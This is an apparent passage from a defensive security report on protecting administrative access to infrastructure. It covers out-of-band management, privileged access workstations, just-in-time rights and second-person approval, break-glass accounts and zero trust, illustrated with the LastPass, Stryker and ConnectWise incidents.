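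In August 2026, the security company runZero announced over a dozen more flaws, in controllers from makers including HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro (TechRadar, *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*). In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) carried runZero's notice of critical flaws in versions of OpenBMC, an open-source firmware, including another way to bypass the login.

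When attackers can bypass the login, network separation may be the only barrier left, and many operators don't have it. RunZero's scans found about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, which Directive 23-02 forbids for US federal agencies. Plumb (2026) reports in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* that another team found more than 36,000 exposed controllers with a weakness that had been public for 13 years. Neither count measures how many of these servers do important work, but attackers can reach the same controllers that the owners would use to recover their servers.

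Equipment that operators buy specifically for out-of-band access can have the same problem. *Compromising the Out-of-Band Management Plane* (Cerne, 2026) describes a flaw in an Opengear console server. An attacker who could reach the server's web page could take control without a password and then access every device connected to its serial ports. Opengear has released a fix. The protocol break that NSA recommends stops an attacker from moving between routers, but it doesn't help if the attacker starts from the console server.

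### A dependency check

An operator can find many of these weaknesses on paper by listing everything the out-of-band path depends on, directly or indirectly, and crossing out anything the main network also needs. If a technician couldn't reach the device with what remains, the path will fail in the outage it was meant for.

Suppose the dental practice's IT company wants a technician to be able to repair its office router from home. It buys a console server with a mobile modem and connects it to the router by a serial cable. This looks like a complete out-of-band path, but the list shows otherwise:

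| The path needs | Does the office network need it too? | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The technician's laptop | No | None needed |
| A mobile carrier | Yes: the same company supplies the office broadband. Strike out. | A SIM card from another carrier |
| The modem's name | Yes: a DNS server in the office translates it. Strike out. | A fixed numerical address, on paper |
| A login for the console server | Yes: the office directory checks it. Strike out. | A break-glass account stored on the console server |
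| The router's password | Yes: it's in a password manager on an office server. Strike out. | A sealed copy outside the office |
| The console server and its cable | No | None needed |
| Electricity | Yes: one power strip feeds both the router and the console server. Strike out. | A small battery for the console server |

In an outage, only two of the seven items would remain available, the technician's laptop at home and the console server in the office, with no way to connect them. The replacements are cheap compared with a second set of switches and cables, and most take less than a day to arrange.

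The company should then go through the revised list again to look for new risks, because an attacker could exploit some of the replacements. A break-glass account, an emergency account outside the normal login system, works when the directory is down, but a technician who leaves the company can still use it unless somebody changes the password. The modem now has a fixed address that strangers can find, so the console server should accept connections only through an encrypted VPN, and someone has to install the server's security updates.

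People also forget things when they write these lists. Rogers held drills before its outage, but they didn't reveal the missing backup links or the shortage of SIM cards. The IT company can test its list by unplugging the office broadband one evening and asking the technician to change a setting on the router from home.

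## Privileged access workstations

In the dependency check, the technician's laptop needed no replacement because it would still work during an outage, but it might not be safe to use. If the technician also reads email and browses the web on it, an attacker who infects the laptop can use the technician's access to get into the console server and the router.

Privileged access workstations (PAWs) are based on the principle that a system can be no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy device that can administer it. The managed system carries out whatever the administrator's device sends, so anyone who controls that device can send commands too. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* explains that later safeguards can strengthen a session, but the device it starts from always limits its security.

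The number of devices also matters, because one infected laptop may be enough for the attacker. If ten administrators each have a 2% chance of an infected laptop in a given year, and the infections are independent, the chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

Suppose the technician opens a malicious attachment and the attacker gains control of the laptop. The management network's firewall lets the laptop through because it's the permitted computer, and the out-of-band VPN accepts the technician's login. A one-time code doesn't help much, since the attacker can use the session after the technician enters the code. If the company grants administrative rights for only an hour, the attacker can wait for that hour. A zero-trust system recognizes both the user and the device, so it allows access unless it detects the infection.

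Controls that run on other machines still have some value. The attacker can't use the laptop to erase logs on a well-protected server. If a colleague must approve each major command, the attacker can't give that approval from the laptop either, but the colleague may well approve a request that comes from the technician's account.

### Building a PAW

A PAW is usually an ordinary business laptop restricted to a few uses. The precautions start before delivery, because someone could tamper with the machine on its way to the buyer. Microsoft recommends hardware that arrives from the manufacturer in a known good state and has a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that protects cryptographic keys. Secure Boot blocks startup software that lacks a valid signature. A management service can check how the machine started, which makes it harder for an attacker to hide beneath the operating system. Disk encryption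 protects the data if someone steals the laptop.

Once the machine is running, an allow-list limits it to approved programs. The administrator has no rights over the PAW, so they can't install a media player or switch off the protections. Petri's *Why Privileged Access Workstations Are Important* also recommends blocking USB sticks and other removable media, or allowing only encrypted ones.

The PAW's connections need an allow-list too. *Privileged Access Workstations* (2025), a specification from the European telecoms standards body ETSI, requires that a PAW have no direct internet access by default. The owner should keep a list of permitted services with a reason for each. The PAW should open all connections itself and accept none from outside. ETSI also bans captive portals, the login pages of hotel and airport wifi, because the PAW would have to relax its rules to load them. A travelling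 administrator can use a company phone as a hotspot instead. A template from Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority is stricter. It requires PAWs to be physically located in a dedicated network segment, which seems to rule out working from a hotel.

A PAW may still need a web browser, since many consoles are websites. Microsoft permits a few well-known administrative sites and blocks everything else, including email.

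An administrator's email and administrative accounts should also be used on separate machines. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Access Workstations* advises blocking ordinary accounts from signing in to a PAW. Restricting the administrative account to PAWs is at least as important, because a stolen password is then useless on any other computer.

The trust principle also applies to the PAW's own settings. If the office's device-management console can install software on the PAW, whoever takes over that console controls the PAW. ETSI therefore allows only another PAW to manage a PAW's controls, and warns organisations not to lock themselves out. A company with a single PAW would have no good way to repair it.

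### Browsing down and browsing up

Administrators still have to read email. They can do so on a second computer, as Microsoft requires, or they can use the PAW to open a remote session on an ordinary desktop elsewhere. Doing the reverse, using an ordinary laptop to open a remote session on a privileged machine, is much more dangerous.

When a PAW opens an ordinary desktop remotely, it sends keystrokes and mouse movements and receives a picture of the screen. If the desktop is infected, the attacker can read the email on it and anything the administrator types into that window. To reach the PAW, the attacker needs a flaw in the remote-desktop program or a careless link between the two machines, such as a shared clipboard.

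If an administrator opens a privileged session from an ordinary laptop that is infected, the attacker can record the password, watch the screen and type commands into the session. A secure machine at the far end doesn't help, because the attacker's commands arrive over the connection the administrator opened.

ETSI calls the safe direction "browse down" and the dangerous one "browse up", terms it takes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It counts connecting from a standard company laptop through a VPN or jump host as browsing up, even if the laptop is hardened. Browsing down still carries some risk, so ETSI recommends extra separation between a PAW and any less trusted system. It also advises against copying and pasting between different operators' networks.

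### Current standards

*Zero Trust & Privileged Administrator Access* (Parsons, 2021) lists trust in management devices as the first theme of the NCSC's advice at the time. In March 2025 the agency announced principles specifically for PAWs in *Privileged access workstations* (NCSC, 2025). According to *Admin Interfaces Under Siege*, the ONE Conference description of an NCSC talk, the guidance is for high-risk administration in office, industrial and telecoms networks, and recognises how hard it is to introduce technical controls at scale.

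ETSI's TS 103 994 series turns these ideas into detailed requirements. Part 1 covers the physical device, Part 2 (July 2025) covers its connections, and a planned Part 3 will cover the wider system. ETSI wrote the series initially for telecoms companies. It defines a PAW by its ability to change "security critical functions", which are functions that could materially affect a whole network or a large part of one. The series cites the UK government's Telecommunications Security Code of Practice, which carries more legal weight than the NCSC principles or ETSI's specification because courts and the regulator Ofcom can take it into account.

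Microsoft defines three increasingly strict device levels. On an "enterprise" device, people can browse freely and install their own programs. On a "specialized" device, they can still browse and read email, but administrators choose the programs. Only the "privileged" level is a PAW. Microsoft wrote its instructions for Windows 10, for which it ended standard support in October 2025, so the settings are more dated than the levels.

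The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions, decides who needs a PAW by how much damage an administrator's access could do. DWP's *Security Standard* (2026), which also binds suppliers, uses four tiers based on NCSC guidance:

| Tier | Example of access | Required route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Creating other highly privileged accounts | PAW by default |
| 1 | Managing several critical cloud services | PAW by default |
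| 2 | Full control of one public web server | Jump host |
| 3 | Resetting a user's password at the help desk | Jump host |

Any exception needs approval and an entry in a risk register. The jump-host rule doesn't apply to web consoles that staff open from the department's own zero-trust devices. The standard also covers privileged access to AI systems, including the ability to change training data or model weights.

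ETSI would not accept the lower half of this table, since it requires a high-trust device for all privileged access. The DWP's approach is cheaper and probably easier to enforce, but it depends on the tiers staying separate. The department reports that attackers increasingly target help-desk staff. If a help-desk worker could reset a Tier 0 administrator's password, an attacker could bypass the PAW by targeting that worker. The standard therefore requires technical controls that stop lower-tier accounts from changing higher-tier credentials. A vendor's console that commands every customer's machines would probably belong in Tier 0 or Tier 1.

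### LastPass, August 2022

In 2022 an attacker used a senior engineer's home computer to obtain keys to backups at LastPass, whose password manager keeps customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), in which the UK's data protection regulator fined LastPass £1,228,283, describes the attack in detail. The attacker copied data and isn't known to have disabled anything, but stolen administrative keys could also give an attacker access to a management plane.

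The attacker first compromised a software developer's company-issued MacBook, though LastPass never established how. After the developer completed the multi-factor login, the attacker used the resulting access to copy 14 of about 200 source code repositories. The copied repositories included an encrypted copy of one key to the backups. To use it, the attacker also needed a decryption key and an access key for Amazon's cloud storage. LastPass kept the decryption key in the work vaults of only four senior engineers.

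In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, LastPass said the attacker targeted one of the four engineers because of the controls protecting its data centres. The engineer opened the work vault on a home desktop that also ran a version of the Plex media server with a known serious flaw. On 12 August, the day after LastPass received its first alert about the MacBook, the attacker exploited the flaw and installed a keylogger, which recorded the engineer's master password. The attacker passed the second login check with a stolen cookie that marked the computer as a trusted device.

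LastPass required staff to use a company laptop and a VPN to reach its internal network remotely. But they could open their work vaults, including the one that held the keys to the backups, over the internet from any computer. The company also encouraged staff to link their personal and work vaults, so that one master password opened both.

LastPass replaced the Amazon access keys between 16 and 18 August as a precaution. The attacker was in the engineer's vault again on 19 August, and presumably found the new keys there. The attacker kept copying data until 22 September, including personal data on 1.6 million UK customers. The passwords in customers' vaults remained encrypted, and the ICO found no evidence of material harm. TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass* notes that researchers have since linked a series of large cryptocurrency thefts to the breach. The link is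 plausible because someone with a copy of a vault can keep guessing at a weak master password.

With a PAW, the engineer could not have installed Plex on the machine that opened the work vault. A keylogger on the home computer would also not have captured the work password if the engineer typed it only on the PAW. But because the vaults were linked, opening the personal vault at home would have exposed the same password. Giving the engineer a PAW might therefore not have helped unless LastPass also unlinked the vaults and, more importantly, blocked every other device from opening the work vault.

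The ICO concluded that restricting the work vaults to company-managed devices would have significantly reduced the risk but not eliminated it, and noted that the compromised MacBook was company-issued. A PAW should reduce the risk further, since most company laptops still have email and a browser.

A PAW probably wouldn't have stopped the theft of the source code, because developers download software and read websites all day, so few could work on one. A PAW also wouldn't have removed the keys from the code or made LastPass notice the copying sooner. Amazon's monitoring raised an alert on 15 October, but the message went to a mailing list made up almost entirely of a sister company's staff, and LastPass's security team learned of it 18 days later. PAWs also don't help when attackers bypass administrators entirely, as they did in the Kaseya attack.

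LastPass banned linked vaults in May 2023 and had given all staff company-owned phones by the end of 2024. In approved cases, its policy still lets staff reach virtual desktops from personal devices. This is browsing up, so a keylogger on the personal device would still record what they type. The risk depends on whether anyone with important keys can use the exception.

### Objections and adoption

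Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how many organisations use PAWs. Kitson (2026), in *Privileged access to devices a mystery to some IT professionals*, reports that a survey by the Irish site TechCentral.ie and DNA IT Solutions found that system access remains a blind spot for customers and managed service providers. Organisations that don't know who has access are unlikely to know which computers those people use.

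Microsoft's *Deploy Cloud Privileged Access Workstations* suggests that organisations that can't afford physical PAWs consider virtual ones in the cloud. ETSI requires a physical device for third parties, and the trust principle supports ETSI, because if an administrator opens a virtual PAW from an everyday laptop, an attacker on the laptop can control it. A virtual PAW is probably still better than nothing, since it gives the organisation a standard, closely controlled place to work. But a company with little money would do better to buy physical PAWs for the few people who could do the most damage, as the DWP's tiers imply.

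Small vendors can control many customers' machines with very few staff, but they may feel that even this level of protection is meant for larger companies. Cyber Essentials, the UK's basic certification scheme, doesn't explicitly require PAWs, according to *United Kingdom*, a guide to the country's rules on privileged access. If the dental practice's IT company has three technicians and 40 clients, and a suitable laptop costs £1,000, three PAWs and a spare would cost £100 per client. Setting them up and maintaining them would probably cost more than the laptops, though equipping three technicians is still far easier than equipping 300.

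Contractors' access is harder to secure because the customer doesn't control their computers. ETSI prefers that the customer supply both the PAW and the account. This is impractical for a service provider with 40 clients, which would need 40 laptops per technician. ETSI therefore lets such a provider use its own PAW if it meets the customer's standard, and requires a penetration test or a risk-based review to check this. The contractor should still log in through the customer's identity provider. A dental practice couldn't assess this itself, so it would have to rely on a certificate or a contract.

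Staff may also work around a PAW because it's inconvenient. Microsoft admits that separate machines are a nuisance, and CISA's *Configure Tactical Privileged Access Workstation* warns that a PAW set up hurriedly during an incident may break tools that responders need. An administrator in a hurry will then use their everyday laptop. Blocking that laptop from the console prevents this more reliably than a written ban. The organisation also has to make the PAW usable by setting it up before an emergency and providing an approved way to transfer files. ETSI suggests running specialist or outdated tools in a virtual machine on the PAW so that they don't weaken the rest of it.

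If PAWs connect through a cloud service that filters their traffic, administrators lose access when that service fails, much as Facebook's engineers did when their internal tools went down. ETSI recommends a backup route that also starts from a PAW and is controlled and monitored like a break-glass account.

Stolen web sessions are a more serious objection, because an attacker who has a valid session cookie may not need the administrator's computer. A PAW makes the theft less likely, since it visits few websites and runs few programs, but it can't make a cloud console reject a cookie already stolen. For consoles on the public internet, ETSI requires a policy that accepts connections only from a trusted source such as a PAW. The console has to apply that policy throughout the session, because a check only at login would let a stolen session continue on the attacker's machine.

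## Granting administrative rights only when needed

A console that accepts connections only from a privileged access workstation (PAW) still needs rules about what each administrator may do. In many organisations, administrators hold standing privilege, which means that someone given full control keeps it even when off duty or reading a status page that requires no special rights. An attacker who takes over the account immediately gets the same control.

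An organisation can limit these rights in several ways:

- Least privilege restricts an account to the actions its owner's job requires, on only the machines the job involves.
- Just-in-time rights restrict the hours during which the account has any administrative power.
- Second-person approval holds back a high-impact command until another authorised person confirms it.

Each of these can exist without the others. Suppose the dental practice's IT company manages 480 computers, twelve for each of its 40 clients. An attacker steals the login of a technician whose role includes erasing computers remotely in case a client loses a laptop.

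| Arrangement | What the attacker can do with the login |
|---|---|
| Standing privilege over all clients | Erase 480 computers at any time |
| Least privilege, with the technician assigned to ten clients | Erase 120 computers at any time |
| Just-in-time rights over all clients | Erase 480 computers, but only while a grant is active |
| Second-person approval for erasing | Request it at any time, but erase nothing unless a colleague agrees |

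### One elevation, step by step

An elevation temporarily raises an account from ordinary to administrative rights. Suppose a technician needs to change the security settings on the dental practice's computers at two in the afternoon. The technician's account is eligible for the role that allows this but doesn't hold it yet.

1. The technician opens the elevation service, chooses the role and the client, asks for two hours and enters the number of the support ticket.
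2. The service makes the technician log in again, ideally by touching a hardware security key. A session that an attacker stole that morning is then not enough. Some systems skip this step for anyone who passed a second login check earlier in the day, which removes much of its value.
3. For a minor role, the service may approve the request automatically. For a powerful one, a colleague reads the reason and accepts or refuses.
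4. The identity provider gives the account the role until 16:05, and the console starts accepting administrative commands from it.
5. The service records the request, the reason, the approver and the times. The console records each command, and both send their records to a log server that the technician can't alter.
6. At 16:05 the identity provider removes the role, so nobody has to remember to do it.

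The colleague in the third step approves a period of access and doesn't see the commands that follow. This is weaker than having a second person approve a particular command, although vendors often call both "approval".

Expiry also doesn't undo changes the account made during the two hours. If the account created another administrator or scheduled a script, that change will still be in place at 16:06. The company has to restrict or review such changes separately.

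### How far exposure falls, and how far risk falls

One measure of exposure is the privileged account-hour, which is one account holding administrative rights for one hour. A week has 168 hours, so twenty administrators with permanent rights make 20 × 168 = 3,360 account-hours a week. If each administrator instead receives rights three times a week for two hours at a time, the total is 20 × 3 × 2 = 120, a fall of about 96%. If each grant lasted eight hours, the total would be 480, a fall of only 86%.

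The risk falls by about as much if the attacker has a stolen password but can use it only briefly and can't pass the fresh login. Each account holds administrative rights for 6 of the 168 hours in a week, so an attacker who tries the password at a random time usually won't be able to do much with the account.

But an attacker on an administrator's device can wait for the next elevation. If the three elevations are evenly spaced, one begins every 56 hours, and an attacker who arrives at a random moment waits 26 hours on average and at most 54. That isn't much of an obstacle, given that the LastPass attacker was still copying data almost six weeks after infecting the engineer's home computer.

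The attacker can also use the infected device to request administrative rights, giving a plausible reason. A hardware key that requires a touch should prevent this, unless the administrator is used to touching it whenever a prompt appears.

Exposure falls even less on a machine that all the administrators share, such as a jump host. If the twenty administrators elevate independently and at random times, the chance that at least one of them holds rights at a given moment is 1 − (1 − 6/168)²⁰, or about 52%. If they elevate only during a 40-hour working week, the chance during those hours is about 96%, so an attacker who controls the jump host would hardly have to wait.

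Just-in-time rights are still worth having. They make forgotten accounts, including those of people who have left, much less dangerous. They also make misuse easier to notice, because a request at three in the morning from somebody on holiday looks odd, while the use of a standing right may look like ordinary work. But account-hours alone are a poor measure of safety, partly because they don't reflect scope. An hour with power over 480 computers counts the same as an hour with power over 12.

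### Requiring a second person

An attacker can wait until a technician has elevated rights, so the most destructive commands need a check that applies even then. With second-person approval, the console shows the technician's command to a group of approvers and runs it only after one of them agrees.

Requiring approval works best for rare commands. The IT company might erase two lost laptops a month, so approval would take a few minutes. If its technicians had to approve fifty routine updates a day, they would soon stop reading the requests. The approver also needs to see how many machines the command affects, because a request to erase one laptop and a request to erase all 480 computers could carry the same ticket number. For a large request, the approver should phone the technician, since an attacker who controls the technician's computer can answer messages sent to it.

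The rule fails if one person controls both accounts. A technician might have two for convenience, or an attacker with enough rights might create a second account and add it to the approvers. The company therefore has to require approval for new administrators and for changes to the group of approvers or the rule itself.

### Stryker, March 2026

On 11 March 2026 attackers used device-management software to erase company devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical technology. Stryker (2026) told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the incident had disrupted its Microsoft environment globally. A day later it reported continuing disruption to order processing, manufacturing and shipping, according to *Stryker provides update after cyberattack*, a summary of the filings by the law firm Knobbe Martens. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) assured hospitals that the company's products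 remained safe to use. Stryker had fully restored operations by 10 April, according to Whooley's *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (2026).

The American Hospital Association noted in *CISA urges organizations to harden endpoint management systems following Stryker cyberattack* that Stryker found no indication of ransomware or malware. One would expect this if the attackers used the management software's own erase function.

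On 18 March CISA (2026) issued an alert with contributions from Microsoft and Stryker. CISA urged organisations to guard against attackers who misuse legitimate device-management software, and to adopt Microsoft's new guidance for Intune, its service for managing laptops and phones. CISA didn't say outright that the attackers had used Intune at Stryker, but its advice strongly suggests they did.

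The number of erased devices is much less certain. Published counts range from about 80,000 to the 200,000 claimed by Handala, the group that took responsibility. CISA gave no number. Stryker has somewhat more than 50,000 employees, so the lower figure would be about one and a half devices per employee and the higher one nearly four. The lower figure is more believable, and Handala had an interest in claiming a large number, as REvil did after the Kaseya attack.

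CISA made three main recommendations:

- Give each administrative role only the permissions it needs, including limits on which users and devices it can affect.
- Require login methods that resist phishing, and block unauthorised access to privileged actions.
- Require approval from a second administrative account for sensitive changes, such as wiping devices, running scripts or altering roles.

Neither CISA nor Stryker appears to have said publicly which of these controls Stryker had turned on, so nobody outside the investigation can be certain that second-person approval was off. It probably was, at least for wiping, because otherwise the attackers would have needed a second account, a careless approver or a way to change the rule. CISA recommended the feature a week later, which also suggests it was off, though agencies often recommend good practice whether or not its absence caused the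 latest attack.

Just-in-time rights would have helped only against some routes into the console. If the attackers had a password for an account with standing privilege, requiring a fresh login with a hardware key could have stopped them. If they controlled an administrator's computer, they could have waited until the administrator next activated the rights. Two hours of access would then have been enough to erase 80,000 devices if the service accepted about eleven commands a second, a rate a script could manage. CISA linked to Microsoft's guide to just-in-time rights among its further resources, but didn't make just-in-time rights a main recommendation.

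Requiring a second person's approval would probably have made more difference, provided it also covered changes to roles and approvers. Narrower roles would have limited the damage even if the attackers had passed every other check. If the devices had been divided equally among ten administrators, one stolen account could have erased only about a tenth of them. An attacker who steals an account that can change everyone's roles can get around that limit, so an organisation should have very few such accounts.

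### ConnectWise Cloud Backup, October 2026

Programs need administrative rights too. ConnectWise, which sells management software to IT service providers, runs a service called Cloud Backup (formerly SkyKick) that copies customers' data from Microsoft 365. Each customer gives the service an application identity (an account that belongs to a program) with permission to read email, documents, Teams data and the directory. The service also needs write permission to restore data.

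In October 2026 attackers obtained a credential for this application, according to IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026), which relays findings from the security company Huntress. This type of credential is stored in the vendor's own Microsoft tenant, so no customer could have leaked it. On the morning of 15 October the attackers used it to request access to one customer's tenant after another, a few seconds apart. This breach of the vendor's own plane let the attackers do anything the backup service could do in each tenant they entered.

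Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state that used AI agents to speed up its work. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that the group had just made more than 151,000 unsuccessful login attempts over four days on 327 user accounts at eight organisations. With the application's credential, the group needed no user's password and faced no second login check.

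How many customers the attackers reached depends on what one counts:

- Microsoft counted more than 2,250 tenants that they tried to enter, but didn't disclose how many they entered.
- Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins in 162 tenants by the evening of 16 October.
- Huntress later saw activity in more than 1,000 tenants and apparent success in more than 300, according to Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*. In some of those 300 the application wasn't present, so a successful sign-in gave no access.

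The attackers therefore got into at least 162 tenants, and perhaps around 300 of those Huntress could observe. It is less clear what they took. Huntress found no sign of mail or file access in the one audit log it had reviewed in detail, but that log does not record directory reads.

Huntress's times suggest that the attackers tried about one tenant every four seconds for more than two hours. Several headlines gave the speed as 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, but at that rate the attackers would have tried all 2,250 tenants in under a minute. The higher figure matches the peak of the earlier password guessing.

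### Why rules for people miss software

Most safeguards for administrators are designed for people. A backup program can't touch a security key or work from a PAW, and it runs every night, when nobody is available to request or approve an elevation. No employee's departure prompts anyone to close its account. Administrators therefore tend to give it standing privilege and forget about it.

Programs with permanent rights can undo much of what just-in-time rights achieve. The twenty administrators in the earlier example reduced their total to 120 account-hours a week, but a single backup program with permanent rights adds 168.

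Customers also have fewer ways to restrict a vendor's program than to restrict their own staff. After attackers targeted another backup vendor, Commvault, CISA's *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025) advised customers to let Commvault's application sign in only from approved network addresses. That restriction could have blocked the ConnectWise attackers, who connected from a hosting company that the backup service didn't normally use. But the setting requires an extra licence and works only for applications that serve a single tenant. Cloud Backup's application served many tenants, so its customers couldn't have used the setting.

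The best equivalent of an expiring grant is a credential that expires quickly. ConnectWise's replacement application uses what Microsoft calls federated identity credentials. The program obtains a short-lived proof of identity from a system that Microsoft's identity provider is configured to trust and exchanges it for access, so it no longer stores a long-lived secret. A thief who copies the proof can use it only briefly, but one who controls the server that requests the proofs can keep requesting new ones, just as an attacker on an administrator's laptop can keep waiting for the administrator's rights to be elevated. When ConnectWise suspended the service, it hadn't established how the original credential leaked, so it's hard to say whether the new design would have prevented the attack.

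Narrow scopes apply least privilege to software. A backup program has to read data every night but write it only during a restore, so a customer could grant write access only when someone requests a restore. The program also does not need to appoint administrators. Microsoft found that in some tenants the attackers' agents had changed credentials, groups and privileged roles, and concluded that a highly privileged application could give access "beyond its originally intended purpose".

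Huntress reported that in one tenant, a related ConnectWise application for managing Teams gave itself the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Microsoft 365. It then added new secrets, valid until 2028, to two other applications, one of which was a service provider's management tool. This all took about five minutes. It happened about two and a half hours before the main wave of sign-ins, and Huntress couldn't tie it to the same attackers.

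Vendors can also make each customer's tenant accept only its own credential, so that a thief who steals one can enter only that tenant. This helps little if the vendor stores thousands of credentials in the same place, so the vendor also needs an hourly limit, enforced outside its program, on how many tenants the program can contact. A limit of 100 tenants an hour would have held the attackers to fewer than 250 attempts in the time they took to try 2,250. A backup service that contacts every customer each night would need a higher limit, or separate limits for different groups of customers.

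### Withdrawing a shared credential

ConnectWise reported that it had identified the issue on 14 October. It disabled seven application identities at 07:00 UTC on 17 October (The Hacker News, *ConnectWise Suspends Cloud Backup After Attackers Compromise Microsoft 365 Tenants*, 2026), two days after the main wave. How much ConnectWise knew on the 14th is unclear, but a vendor can't wait two days when attackers try a new tenant every few seconds. ConnectWise's technology chief, David Raissipour, said afterwards that people reviewing logs can't keep up with attacks this fast.

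Withdrawing the credential blocked new sign-ins with it, but access that Microsoft's identity provider had already granted could continue until it expired. ConnectWise also warned that the step "does not reverse changes previously made inside a tenant". A secret that an attacker had added to another application would still work. ConnectWise can't see into its customers' tenants, so each customer or service provider had to check for such secrets itself. Dustin Bolander, who runs a service provider and a Microsoft 365 management company, told Burke that nobody would ever know how many tenants the attackers had breached.

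The shutdown also stopped the service for customers the attackers had never touched. Kovar (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO*, reports that more than 2,300 of ConnectWise's partners, mostly IT service providers, lost the service. It returned on 28 October, eleven days later. Part of the delay came from Microsoft, which wanted to be sure that the company registering the new application was really ConnectWise.

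Partners then had to grant access again for every tenant, which took five to ten minutes each, according to *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running* (Burke, 2026). For a provider with 40 clients, that is three to seven hours of work. With separate credentials, ConnectWise might have been able to cut off only the affected tenants, but it would first have needed to know which ones they were.

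ConnectWise also replaced the credentials of all its services and began requiring a second login check on a few test accounts that lacked one. Nobody has publicly linked those accounts to the leak.

### Break-glass accounts

Getting temporary administrative rights depends on the identity provider, the elevation service and sometimes a colleague to approve the request. If any of these is unavailable during an outage, administrators can't get the rights they need to repair it. At Rogers, most staff lost phone and internet service when the network failed, so a request for approval might have reached nobody.

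Organisations that use just-in-time rights keep a few emergency "break-glass" accounts, which hold their rights permanently. On a router or console server, such an account can exist on the device itself and work without the identity provider. A cloud service usually has no separate login system, so the customer creates the account in the same directory as the others and exempts it from some of the usual rules. This helps if a rule locks out every administrator or the only approver is unreachable, but not if the vendor's identity provider is down.

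Break-glass accounts attract attackers because they combine standing privilege with fewer checks. They also reduce the benefit of just-in-time rights. Microsoft recommends keeping at least two. Two accounts add 336 account-hours a week to the 120 in the earlier example, for a total of 456. The reduction from 3,360 is then 86% instead of 96%, and break-glass accounts make up nearly three quarters of the remaining hours.

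Emergency accounts are easier to protect than twenty ordinary accounts, because nobody should be using them for routine work. Any login is an emergency, a test or an attack, so it should set off an alarm that reaches several people by a route that doesn't depend on the failed system. The company can lock a hardware key for each account in a different safe. It can also put the key in one person's safe and the PIN in another's, so that logging in still takes two people when the approval service is down. An attacker who has become a Global Administrator can delete the emergency accounts or change their credentials, so those changes should set off the alarm too.

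A break-glass account doesn't need every right either. Its purpose is to restore access, and an administrator in an outage seldom needs to erase thousands of devices. If the console allows it, the company can require a second person to approve mass erasure even from these accounts. The drawback is that nobody can erase devices in bulk while the approval service is down.

The company should also practise using its emergency accounts, because one can stop working without anybody noticing. Somebody may have disabled it as unused, or introduced a security rule that doesn't exempt it. Twice a year, a technician could take the key from the safe, sign in, check that the alarm reaches the right people, and change any password the test revealed.

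## Zero-trust designs for management access

Rights that expire after two hours limit how long an attacker can misuse an account, but they don't show who is using it in that time. Zero trust addresses this by checking each request and continuing to check after access begins. NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines it in SP 800-207 as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Designers assume that an attacker is already inside the network, so they trust a connection from the office no more than one from a hotel.

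NIST compares the older approach to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area then counts as trusted. It calls such an area an implicit trust zone and recommends making it as small as possible by moving the checkpoint close to whatever it protects. Viasat's "trusted management segment" was a large implicit trust zone, because an attacker who got past the VPN could move on to the modem controls.

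### One request, step by step

NIST divides the checkpoint into a policy engine, which decides whether to grant access, a policy administrator, which carries out the decision, and a policy enforcement point, which opens, monitors and closes the connection. The policy administrator is a program, despite its name, and some products combine it with the engine.

Suppose a technician at the dental practice's IT company is working from home on a PAW and wants to open the management console.

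1. An agent on the PAW sends the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
2. The engine checks who the technician is, using proof from the identity provider, and whether the account currently has the right to use the console.
3. It checks the device, including whether the company owns it, whether its updates are current and whether anyone has altered its approved software.
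4. It checks the context, such as the time, the location, the technician's recent behaviour and any reports of attacks under way.
5. It compares the results with the console's own requirements, which might include a hardware security key, and logs its decision.
6. If the engine approves, the policy administrator creates a credential for this session and instructs the enforcement point in front of the console to accept the connection. The PAW then connects over an encrypted link.

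The engine can require every criterion to be met, or it can compute a weighted score and approve any request above a threshold. With a score, strong evidence on one criterion can make up for weak evidence on another. Scoring may be fine for the office calendar, but requiring every criterion is safer for a console that can erase 480 computers.

NIST also distinguishes engines that evaluate each request alone from those that use recent history. In its example, a personnel officer normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, and an engine that uses history can raise an alert when the number passes 100. A technician who usually restarts five computers a day and suddenly restarts hundreds would stand out in the same way.

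The device check depends on the device reporting its condition accurately. Parsons points out that an attacker with enough privileges on a computer can undermine the software agent that checks its health, and recommends cryptographic measurements tied to a chip in the device, which can reveal altered firmware or programs. Parsons's company sells this kind of product, but the point is sound. Even with these measurements, an attacker who misuses an approved program without altering it may get through.

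### When a check fails during a session

Suppose the technician has been connected for twenty minutes when the PAW reports an unapproved program. The engine withdraws its approval, and the policy administrator signals the enforcement point to close the connection. In a less serious case, such as an expired login, the policy administrator can pause the session until the technician logs in again.

Closing the connection doesn't cancel commands already sent. A script that erases one computer a second takes eight minutes to erase all 480. If the system repeats its checks every ten minutes, an attack that starts just after one check will be over before the next.

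The enforcement point may also have little information about what the technician is doing. NIST notes that a checkpoint can't apply policies beyond its own position in the flow of traffic, and a gateway in front of a console may be able to inspect only an encrypted connection to it. In that case, "per-request" checking means checking each connection, not each command. To check commands, the company needs a console that queries the engine before running them, or at least one that limits their number and requires a second person to approve the dangerous ones.

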